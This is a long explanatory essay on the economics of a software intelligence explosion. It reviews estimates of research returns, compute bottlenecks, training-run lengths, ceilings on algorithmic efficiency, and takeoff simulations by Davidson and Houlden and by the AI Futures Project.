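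Davidson also argues that software progress reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have historically raised the efficiency of both experiments and training runs. If a doubling of efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips, both inputs double, and so does research effort, whatever the value of σ. The threshold for acceleration is then r above 1 again, and the fixed stock of computing power is no longer a bottleneck.

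This result requires the two kinds of efficiency to improve together, and they may not, because experiments consist largely of training models, while AI labour consists of running them. Suppose the number of experiments rises by only 41 per cent each time the number of AI researchers doubles, so that experiments double once for every two doublings of researchers. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually grows only as fast as the experiments, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Eth and Davidson's adjustment for fixed chips, which halved their range for r, has the same effect.

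The reply also has trouble with near-frontier experiments. A laboratory normally uses better algorithms to train a more capable model on the same chips, so a test at that model's scale uses as much computing power as before. Efficiency gains cancel out for this reason in Whitfill and Wu's second version. The laboratory could avoid this by training its best model with less compute and using the rest for experiments. But then its AI researchers would grow in number without becoming more capable, which is the "labour explosion" that Ord describes.

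Smaller experiments might help more. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the computing power of one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu model this possibility and find that a constant saving doesn't change the condition for an explosion, since human researchers can already use it. Small tests would remove the bottleneck only if AI kept getting better at learning from them, so that the tests could keep shrinking.

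Finally, Davidson argues that better researchers choose better experiments. Whitfill and Wu's model treats all labour as equally skilled, so it can't represent this. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, a researcher who always picked the right one would make as much progress with the existing chips as ordinary researchers would with 20 times as many chips. This gain is limited because the success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, though a very good researcher might also find larger improvements.

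Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at such choices. Anthropic's Favaro and Clark compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic was assessing its own model, and the comparison doesn't measure how much experimental compute the better decisions would save. Still, this is the strongest of Davidson's replies to the objection, because it applies even if the stock of chips is fixed and experiments still need a lot of compute.

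### Algorithms that work best at large scale

The case for small experiments assumes that an improvement found on a small model also works on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied how the benefit of past improvements depends on scale. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find which inventions were responsible.

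They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the modern components gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped, so the measured total over the LSTM, an older type of network, was 7.9-fold rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, still nearly 300 times too small.

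They then compared LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. On their fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the gap. They extrapolated these curves to 2023 computing budgets and got the following breakdown.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
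| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that help about equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes depend on scale, and they account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured in doublings. For a training run of 10^16 operations, about a millionth of the 2023 budget, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

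The exact figures are fragile because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, and extrapolated to vastly larger runs. If the gap between the slopes of the two curves were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total would range from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold, even with the curves fixed at a point within the tested range. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in all these variations. The experiments cover only pretraining and inventions up to 2023, so they don't show whether more recent gains from post-training follow the same pattern.

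The study gives mixed support for testing on small models. Small tests work well for the many minor changes whose benefits don't depend on scale, and even a small Transformer clearly beats an LSTM. But the rule for balancing model size and data that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 turned out to be wrong, partly because they had derived it from small models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the penalty for following this rule first shrinks as models grow and then increases. They also suggest that some algorithms might perform worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, and a laboratory that ran only small tests would discard these.

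Scale-dependence also affects the estimates of r. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger Transformers, all with the same design, gains about 63 per cent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with a slightly simpler Transformer. Because the design stays the same, the 63 per cent comes entirely from growth in compute and would stop if compute stopped growing. An r based on such figures would be too high to apply to a software intelligence explosion.

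Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the dependence on scale may be even stronger than this. The largest supposedly scale-independent gain in Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown is a twofold gain from "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. Other studies estimate this gain at 7-fold or 20-fold for large training runs and find that it grows with compute. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also seems to need a fairly large model, because a model that almost never succeeds has few successes to learn from. But no one has measured how the benefits of this kind of training change with scale.

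### If compute stopped growing

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms are useful only when there is enough training compute to exploit them:

capability = (the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute) × training compute

Suppose training compute is fixed at 100 units. Raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing, because compute is now the smaller of the two numbers. Capability stalls at the square of training compute, however good the algorithms become. If the laboratory then doubles its compute, capability quadruples to 40,000, because the laboratory can use more of the efficiency it already has. Automated research could then produce many excellent algorithms that would not raise capability until new chips arrived.

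Cunningham and colleagues also offer an explanation of the historical pattern that would make an explosion more likely. Laboratories expected to have much more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well at large scale and had little reason to look for ones that made the most of limited compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would shift towards the second kind, as academics with few chips already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change.

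The 700-fold fall in the computation needed to match GPT-2 fits this explanation, because progress continued even as the training runs that matched it became smaller. But some of the ideas behind the fall probably came from research on much larger models, so it supports the explanation only partly.

Forethought adds that scale-dependence makes past progress a less reliable guide, and that it could mislead in either direction. Progress at a fixed level of compute was slower than the headline figures imply, which is evidence against an explosion. But each new level of compute may also make different algorithms worth finding, so laboratories that automate research after another large increase in compute might have many unexplored improvements available on the chips they already own. We can only guess how many, whereas the slower progress at fixed compute follows from the measurements. Overall,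 then, Gundlach and colleagues' findings make an explosion on fixed chips somewhat less likely.

### Human judgement and data

Human judgement, like chips, could be a bottleneck. Suppose a research project takes ten days, and one of those days is spent on decisions only a person can make well, such as which result is worth pursuing. If AI does everything else instantly, the project still takes a day, so research goes at most ten times as fast. The evidence on whether AI lacks such judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another that found AI weak at both choosing research and carrying it out. Full automation would by definition remove this bottleneck, but until then the need for human judgement could prevent r from having its full effect.

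A shortage of data could also hold back capability even as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues (2024) argue that this is unlikely, because most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. Selecting data better may help less than small experiments suggest. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training text improved models trained with little compute but made models worse when they were trained with enough compute.

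Automated research could produce more exercises with checkable answers, but that wouldn't help much with skills such as running a company, where the outcome of a decision may take years to appear.

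## How long each round of improvement takes

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips, data and good judgement has to wait before one improvement helps it find the next. A better training method doesn't make the AI systems doing the research more capable until the laboratory has trained a new model with it, which can take months. Ord calls the length of one round, from one system to its improved successor, the generation time. He argues that it matters more than the size of each improvement for whether growth could become singular.

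### What smooth equations leave out

In Jones's equation, the current rate of improvement depends on current efficiency, as if every discovery went into use instantly. This causes no problem when rounds are very short. Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length, which are often too short to hear. In AI, a round can last months or years, and a smooth equation can then be badly wrong.

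Suppose A starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A² per year. If it improves continuously, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If improvements take effect only at the end of each year, A rises from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years. This growth is faster than exponential, but A is finite at every date because any period contains a finite number of rounds and each one adds a finite amount.

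Doubling times that shrink towards zero show that growth is accelerating, but not that it will reach infinity in a finite time. In the fifth year of this example, A doubles every 34 days on average, and in the sixth year every 17 days, although each round still takes a full year. A smooth equation can include this wait by making today's rate of improvement depend on capability one round ago. Ord points out that if the wait has a fixed length, this equation can't reach infinity either.

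### Rounds that keep shrinking

In Chalmers's speed explosion, each round takes half as long as the one before (two years, one year, six months and so on), for a total of four years. The original version, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was slower and depended on money. It assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while humans do the research, and every two years once there are as many AI computer scientists as human ones. Cheaper computing then lets the same budget buy more AI scientists, who reduce the cost even faster.

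If one year's spending, at the starting price, would buy AI equal to the whole human computer science community, Solomonoff's equations reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending they take 11 years, and with a hundredth they take 21.5, so a 100-fold budget cut adds only about 17 years. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, and for the 11-year case he predicted only that the AI community would grow at least 100-fold. In his equations, new AI scientists also start work as soon as the money is spent, with no time allowed for designing chips or building factories.

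The roboticist Hans Moravec simplified the idea in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), which assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed. If a constant number of humans add knowledge at a steady pace, the result is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers create the knowledge at a rate proportional to their own speed, that speed reaches infinity in a finite time. His *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) shows how the timing depends on the exponent in the smooth equation. If computing power starts out growing at a pace that would double it in two years, it reaches infinity after about 3 years with an exponent of 2, 29 years with 1.1, and nearly 290 years with 1.01.

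Ord credits Moravec with noticing that the total time can be finite even if each round doesn't take half as long as the one before. If the second generation of machines is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times, the fourth sixteen times, and so on, rounds that begin at two years add up to less than 40 months. If the machines are only two, three and four times as fast, and so on, the total time grows without limit and growth never reaches a singularity.

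All these models let the length of a round shrink toward zero. Suppose instead that no round in the four-year example can take less than a month, however fast the researchers think. The first five rounds still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it and every later round now take a month. After four years, when the original formula reaches infinity, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles every month, or grows 4,096-fold a year, and the percentage growth rate stops rising.

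If each round takes at least six months, computers would be 16 times as fast after four years and would then speed up fourfold a year. Eth and Davidson thought AI software was already improving at about that pace in 2025. The same feedback loop can therefore lead to growth far faster than any in history or to growth at a familiar rate, depending on the minimum length of a round.

### The condition for singular growth

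Ord's main theorem covers any growth that comes in rounds. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds, however many there are, add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time.
- Capability passes every finite level if the rounds continue for long enough.

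If the lengths of the rounds don't add up to a finite total, only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has an upper limit, it stays below that limit even after infinitely many rounds. But if the lengths add up to a finite total and capability has no upper limit, capability passes any given level after a finite number of rounds. Those rounds all finish before the total time has elapsed, so capability passes every level before then.

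A singularity requires both conditions, however strongly one of them is met. If rounds have a minimum length, capability could grow by a larger factor every round and still never become infinite in finite time. Such super-exponential growth without a singularity is rare in the smooth equations, but it is the normal result of strong feedback when growth comes in rounds. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can get arbitrarily short, so he regards this kind of growth as the default for AI.

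Singular growth isn't necessarily faster in practice. Suppose the first round takes a year, each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and the gains are 1 point, then half a point, then a third, and so on. Both conditions hold, and capability reaches infinity after ten years. Yet one day before then, it has risen by less than 5 points. A system that doubles its capability every month never reaches infinity, but it would change the world much sooner. For forecasting, the length of the shortest possible round matters more than whether a curve is singular.

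### How long real rounds take

AI could improve itself through several loops of very different lengths. Ord gives the durations for the first, third and fourth loops in the table, and Eth and Davidson describe the second.

| What the AI improves | How long a round takes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and instructions | seconds | the model |
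| Post-training | much less than pretraining in 2025, but getting longer | the pretrained model underneath |
| Pretraining | months | the chips |
| Chip-making equipment, such as a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography | decades | |

The fastest loop seems to be an exception to the minimum, because an AI could redesign its own scaffolding thousands of times a day, but Ord doubts this would improve the AI much. Scaffolding is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. For example, if better scaffolding can at most double what a model achieves, the AI might find the whole gain in an afternoon and then have to wait months for a new model.

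A fast loop therefore determines the pace of progress only while it keeps producing improvements. After that, the pace depends on the next loop in the table. In a software intelligence explosion, the slowest loop that affects the pace is probably pretraining.

### Whether training runs can keep getting shorter

Eth and Davidson argue that the length of training runs would delay a software intelligence explosion but probably not prevent one. A laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, the laboratory could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. They write that the length of runs could eventually approach zero, as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last.

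They also point out that today's training runs are long partly by choice. Companies weigh the benefit of finishing early against the price of computing power, and would prefer much shorter runs if a new model became outdated within weeks. Laboratories might avoid full retraining by briefly fine-tuning a model or modifying parts of it.

This is a good argument that runs could become much shorter, but not that they could approach zero. If runs take 60, 40, 30, 25 and 22.5 days, and the savings keep halving, each run is shorter than the last but none ever takes less than 20 days. Cutting a run from 60 days to one would take a 60-fold gain in efficiency, or about six doublings, none of which would make the model more capable. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency to reach a physical limit eventually, so these gains would run out.

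Training is also only one part of a round. If designing and testing a new model can't be done in less than two weeks, each round will take at least that long, however fast training becomes. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that every approach without long training runs might fail, and that it might not be possible to shorten each run while keeping the returns to research high enough.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, estimates how much retraining delays acceleration. Davidson's best guess is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining it has to double six times, because the laboratory uses one doubling to halve the length of its training runs. Acceleration then takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining slows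 the most explosive scenarios the most. In an extreme scenario where the pace would otherwise double after one doubling of software, retraining raises the requirement to two.

The estimate assumes that a laboratory can spread training over enough chips. A training run is a long series of small updates to the model, each starting from the result of the last, so extra chips may stop helping at some point. Davidson says retraining could slow an explosion much more if this happens.

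His spreadsheet model gives longer delays. It starts when AI takes over all the research, with software progress about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half of the computing power then goes to research and half to retraining. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | First training run took 30 days | First training run took 100 days |
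|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20 per cent longer in the first estimate. The first estimate is lower because it assumes that AI takes over research gradually and that laboratories shorten their training runs before full automation. The spreadsheet assumes that AI takes over suddenly, while runs are still long. A gradual approach to full automation could therefore lead to a faster explosion afterwards.

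Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already shrunk to about a month, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. Even this timeline may be too short, because the spreadsheet treats retraining as continuous, with every bit of it immediately making the AI researchers more productive. The spreadsheet can reach infinity only because it has no separate rounds. A laboratory that had to finish training each AI model before using it would wait longer for every gain.

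### The phases of an explosion

Ord expects the shortest possible round to shape the whole course of an explosion. If each round raises capability by a constant percentage, growth goes through four phases:

1. Humans do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at the pace they set.
2. AI takes over more of the work, and rounds get shorter. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
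3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows until the curve levels off.

If each round raises capability by 50 per cent and takes a year, capability grows 1.5-fold a year. If rounds shrink to a month, it grows about 130-fold a year until it nears the ceiling. But the percentage may not stay constant. If each round instead added the same absolute amount, growth in the third phase would be linear.

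During the second phase, nobody could tell from the growth curve whether rounds would eventually reach a minimum length. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the trend implies infinitely many rounds within ten years. A one-month minimum would not affect the curve for the first nine years. Evidence about the minimum has to come from the rounds themselves, such as how much of each is training and testing that can't be rushed. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning in post-training.

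He also warns that progress could be too fast to manage even without singular growth. If AI made research ten times as fast as humans alone could, and that speed-up stayed constant, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance. In 1985, Solomonoff had imagined a more extreme case, a scientific community 100 times its existing size. He compared its effect to the arrival of relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year.

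## How far software progress could run before it levels off

The last of Ord's four phases begins when capability nears a ceiling. If the ceiling is close, even a strong feedback loop produces only a short burst of progress. If it is many factors of ten away, the burst could take AI far beyond human ability before progress levels off.

### Ceilings and diminishing returns

Diminishing returns slow growth but don't limit how far it can go. In Jones's equation, efficiency eventually passes any given level, even if its growth keeps slowing. A ceiling, by contrast, is a level that efficiency can't pass regardless of time or effort.

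The simplest equation for growth towards a ceiling is the logistic one:

growth rate of A = k × (1 − A/K)

Here K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below it. At a hundredth of the ceiling, growth is 1 per cent slower than it would be without a ceiling. At half the ceiling it is half as fast, and at the ceiling it is zero, so the curve is S-shaped. The table compares three processes that all start at 1 and at first grow about fourfold a year.

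| Years | Steady growth | Diminishing returns (λ = 0.3, β = 0.5) | Ceiling at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 24 | 60 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 95 | 506 |
| 10 | 1 million | 990 | 999 |
| 20 | 1 trillion | 16,000 | 1,000 |

After ten years, the second and third processes have reached almost the same level, but the second is still growing by nearly half every year while the third has stopped.

For the first three years, the process with a ceiling stays within about 6 per cent of steady growth. Estimates of AI efficiency are much less precise than that, so nobody can locate a ceiling from past growth until progress is already slowing.

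Ord applies the same idea to accelerating growth by subtracting a damping term that is negligible at first and increases until it cancels the growth. The damping might come from running out of room for improvement, or from the difficulty of managing an ever larger and more complex system. In the second case, growth would stop before AI reached the best possible design, so a plateau wouldn't prove that no better design exists.

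### Where the ceilings might be

The highest ceiling is the limit of intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Nobody has a way to measure how far away this limit is.

Limited resources set a lower ceiling. The solar system has one of the galaxy's about 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow. Silicon chips also have a limit, which may be far below what physics allows. Neither limit matters much for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed.

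The most important limits on software progress are in algorithms and data. The best possible neural network might be much less capable than the best possible program of some other kind running on the same chips. Training data also leaves out much of what people know, especially skills they can't put into words and the context in which they use them, so even an extremely intelligent AI could lack those skills. Ord adds that progress might stall before reaching any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI that started the process.

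He warns against assuming that every explosion ends in perfect rationality. An explosion could stop far below that, and two that began with different algorithms or data could stop at different levels.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, compare AI training with human learning to get a rough estimate of how far algorithms could improve. They assume that training the first AI able to automate all AI research takes 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. On these figures, AI training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Because both numbers are uncertain, they give a range of 100 to 1 million times.

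They then ask how much human learning itself could improve. The table gives their guesses.

| Improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| Studying only relevant material | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
| Combining the strengths of different people | 3- to 10-fold |
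| Better learning algorithms | 3- to 30-fold |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3- to 10-fold |

These gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated AI researchers.

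The largest estimated gain comes from comparing the brain with language models. A common rule is to train language models on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses but receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if each second counts as one piece. By this rule, the brain has far too many connections for the data it receives, and a smaller network that learned from more data could match it with four to five orders of magnitude less computation. However, counting one piece of data per second is arbitrary. If each second of sight and sound counted as a thousand pieces, the gain would be much smaller. Davidson and Houlden also acknowledge that the rule may not apply to brains at all.

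There is little historical precedent for gains this large. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of matching GPT-2 rose by two orders of magnitude in three years, and Davidson and Houlden don't know of a much larger gain in Epoch's data. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold improvement from 2012 to 2023, a little over four orders of magnitude, but most of it seems to have depended on larger training runs. The brain is good evidence that AI training could become much more efficient, but estimates of how far efficiency could rise beyond the brain's are mostly guesswork.

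### A simulation of a software intelligence explosion

Davidson and Houlden use this estimate to simulate what happens once AI can do all AI research. They take this to mean that a laboratory can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They assume that the stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the process for safety checks or to work out what is happening.

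The simulation needs four inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

**Initial speed-up.** Five AI researchers estimated how much this extra labour would speed up AI progress, and their answers averaged 5-fold. If software accounts for half of progress, software would have to improve about 10 times as fast. When the researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the same calculation gave 28-fold. A simple economic model gave 15-fold, and researchers' estimates of how much they would slow down with a tenth of the compute led to a figure of 21-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, because weaker AI systems would already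 have found some of the easy improvements.

**Returns to research.** They start with an estimate of r for computer vision, 1.4, and raise it to 4 to include new capabilities and post-training. They then lower it to 1.2 because the number of chips is fixed and because they expect returns to worsen before full automation. Their r already allows for labour being only half of research effort, so progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.

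The effective compute used to train AI, which combines chips and efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Each tenfold improvement left before software reaches its ceiling therefore counts as about a year of progress at that rate.

**Returns to parallel labour** measure how many times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of labour suddenly doubles. The median of 0.3 comes from multiplying λ, set at 0.6, by labour's half share of research effort.

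The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Start with the recent time in which software doubles, which they put at three months, and divide it by the initial speed-up. With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days.
2. Double the level of software and move the clock forward by that time.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p × (1/r − 1)). It gets shorter if r is above 1 and longer if r is below 1.
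4. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the ceiling.
5. Go back to step 2.

The fourth step is to account for the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in doublings, and progress slows from then on. If r starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for almost three-quarters of the way.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. The table shows how often a given amount of AI progress happened within a given period.

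| AI progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round the chances for a single year to 60 and 20 per cent. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's o3 reasoning model.

Six years of progress would multiply effective compute by a million. Using an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden suggest this could turn 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think at 30 times human speed into 30 million superintelligent AIs that think at 120 times human speed.

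### What drives the result

The initial speed-up matters most for the one-year figures. Because software accounts for half of recent progress, three years of AI progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. If the pace stayed constant after the initial jump, about 60 per cent of the assumed range of speed-ups would be high enough. Ten years of progress in one year would require a speed-up of 20, and about 17 per cent of the range is above that. The simulation, which allows for later acceleration and slowdown, gives almost the same figures, 57 and 18 per cent.

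In a run with every input at its median, the ceiling is 88 doublings of software away if a year of AI progress corresponds to eight doublings. The pace rises by about a third over the first 15 doublings and then falls. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, compared with 32 if the pace had stayed constant. The median case is therefore mostly one large jump in speed, followed by a long slowdown.

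Feedback matters much more for the extreme outcomes. With r at 2.4 instead of 1.2, the pace peaks at more than fifty times its initial value. If the pace stayed constant, only about 21 per cent of the assumed speed-ups would be large enough to fit three years of progress into four months, and none would be large enough to fit ten years. In the simulation, which includes feedback, those shares rise to 41 and 12 per cent. Returns to research and the distance to the ceiling therefore determine whether there is a brief, extremely fast period, while the initial speed-up largely determines how much progress occurs in a typical first year.

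That speed-up depends on how well labour can replace experiments, which is unresolved. The simulation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If it were 0.5 and experiments had half the weight, even unlimited labour would at most double the pace of progress, which is the bottom of the range assumed for the speed-up. The 60 per cent figure would then be much too high.

Davidson and Houlden also tried two variants. The first allows for the time it takes to retrain models, which hardly changes the results. The second starts before full automation, with AI's contribution growing over five years, and raises the chance of ten years' progress in one year from about one in five to 32 per cent. They think this is because they gave that variant higher returns to research and a more distant ceiling. They say their broad conclusion survives, but the increase is large.

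They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. The model doesn't describe how AI would make the improvements, and it leaves out both radically new methods and the possibility that current ones stop working soon after full automation. It also assumes that r falls steadily as software approaches its ceiling, but returns might instead collapse early or stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

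Even so, the simulation helps rule out some scenarios. Fitting 30 years of progress into one year would require either a ceiling 30 orders of magnitude away or a new kind of AI that gets far more out of the same effective compute. Under less extreme assumptions, a software intelligence explosion could be dramatic without approaching the days-long takeoff that Bostrom considered possible.

### A takeoff driven by better research judgement

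The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, built a model around a different source of acceleration. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) follows AI through three stages. AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers at research taste (skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results), and finally improves itself without human help.

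Research taste is central to the model because experiments need chips. Once coding takes little effort, additional coding helps less and less, but better taste gets more out of every experiment. The group asks whether better taste alone could sustain acceleration after full automation. It could if AI's taste improved faster than good ideas became harder to find.

With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling of the factor by which AI speeds up research would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. If the first doubling took three months, the fifth would take about six, and the first five together would take about 22. In the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With the same three-month start, the first five would have taken about eight months.

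The inputs are very uncertain. The doublings get faster in 38 per cent of simulations, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* model. The drop from the earlier forecast comes mostly from a new estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which the group based on how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures. This evidence is indirect, since progress at chess or image recognition may not resemble progress at choosing experiments.

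AI can keep advancing even when taste alone isn't enough, because the model also lets the supply of chips grow. In the model, superintelligence has a 26 per cent chance of arriving within a year of fully automated coding, and a 43 per cent chance within three years. Superintelligence here means AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. In some simulations, the explosion stalls below this level until the laboratory gets more chips.

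Lifland's own estimates are slightly higher, at 30 and 60 per cent. He thinks the model leaves out some things that would speed up a takeoff, such as automated chip production and a shift towards research that needs less compute. The model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland guesses that a shortage of data would delay the automation of coding somewhat, and could also delay what follows. Kokotajlo trusts the model less about the speed of takeoff than about when it will begin. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates only slightly earlier.

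Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario, while the AI Futures model gives a 38 per cent chance of one at least as fast. Growing compute probably explains part of the difference.

The ceiling matters less in the AI Futures model. The group says it slows progress somewhat but usually has little effect on how soon AI reaches superintelligence. That makes sense, since a ceiling far above the chosen milestone does little to delay it.

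### Growth spurts

Both models treat software as a single quantity with a single ceiling, but software has many parts, and AI may be good at improving only some of them. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

One cause is a low ceiling on a particular part, as with kernels that already run at 50 per cent efficiency. The other is a part that AI can't improve. In the earlier example, the total compute is the sum of what two processes use, so if AI improves only process 2, the total can never fall below what process 1 uses. If the two start out equal, overall efficiency can at most double, even if process 2 eventually needs no compute. If process 2 starts with 90 per cent of the compute, the limit is tenfold. The lowest ceiling in Davidson and Houlden's range is six orders of magnitude away, which is a millionfold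 gain. To reach it, the parts that AI can't improve would have to start with no more than a millionth of the compute, which is a demanding condition.

Acceleration would end well before this limit, because improvements to process 2 matter less as its share of the cost shrinks. With the earlier values of λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, overall efficiency accelerates only while process 2 makes up more than about 88 per cent of the cost. If its share starts at 95 per cent, the acceleration ends when overall efficiency has risen about 2.4-fold. Progress then slows as overall efficiency approaches its limit of 20 times the starting level.

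A stalled spurt could restart if AI learned to improve process 1 as well. This might lead to a series of spurts, each ending when a different part became the bottleneck. Early in a spurt, a laboratory would find it hard to tell whether a long explosion had begun. It would have to know what share of its costs came from the parts that AI was improving.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes little time or compute. A program that makes a model run faster can be timed within minutes, but a new model design may need an expensive training run before anyone knows whether it works. Rapid gains in running speed are therefore weak evidence that AI will soon be able to design better models.

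### Acceleration confined to tasks that are easy to check

The same difference between tasks could produce a narrow acceleration, in which AI's research skills improve rapidly while it remains mediocre at tasks such as managing staff or negotiating a contract.

A narrow acceleration is plausible because developers can train AI on problems that a computer can check. A computer can run a program against a set of tests or verify a formal proof, so a model can practise on millions of such problems and learn from every result. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration could cover much of coding and mathematics, as well as the search for better algorithms. Its effects on the economy would be very uneven.

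The earlier condition for capability to accelerate applies to broad abilities too:

direct effect + narrow feedback loop + change in pass-through > 1

Pass-through is how much broad ability rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The last term is the percentage change in pass-through for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5 and the narrow loop contributes 0.7. The total is 1.2, so efficiency accelerates. If pass-through also falls by 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency, the total for broad abilities is 0.9, and their growth slows. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, each further 1 per cent gain would add half as much broad ability as at the start.

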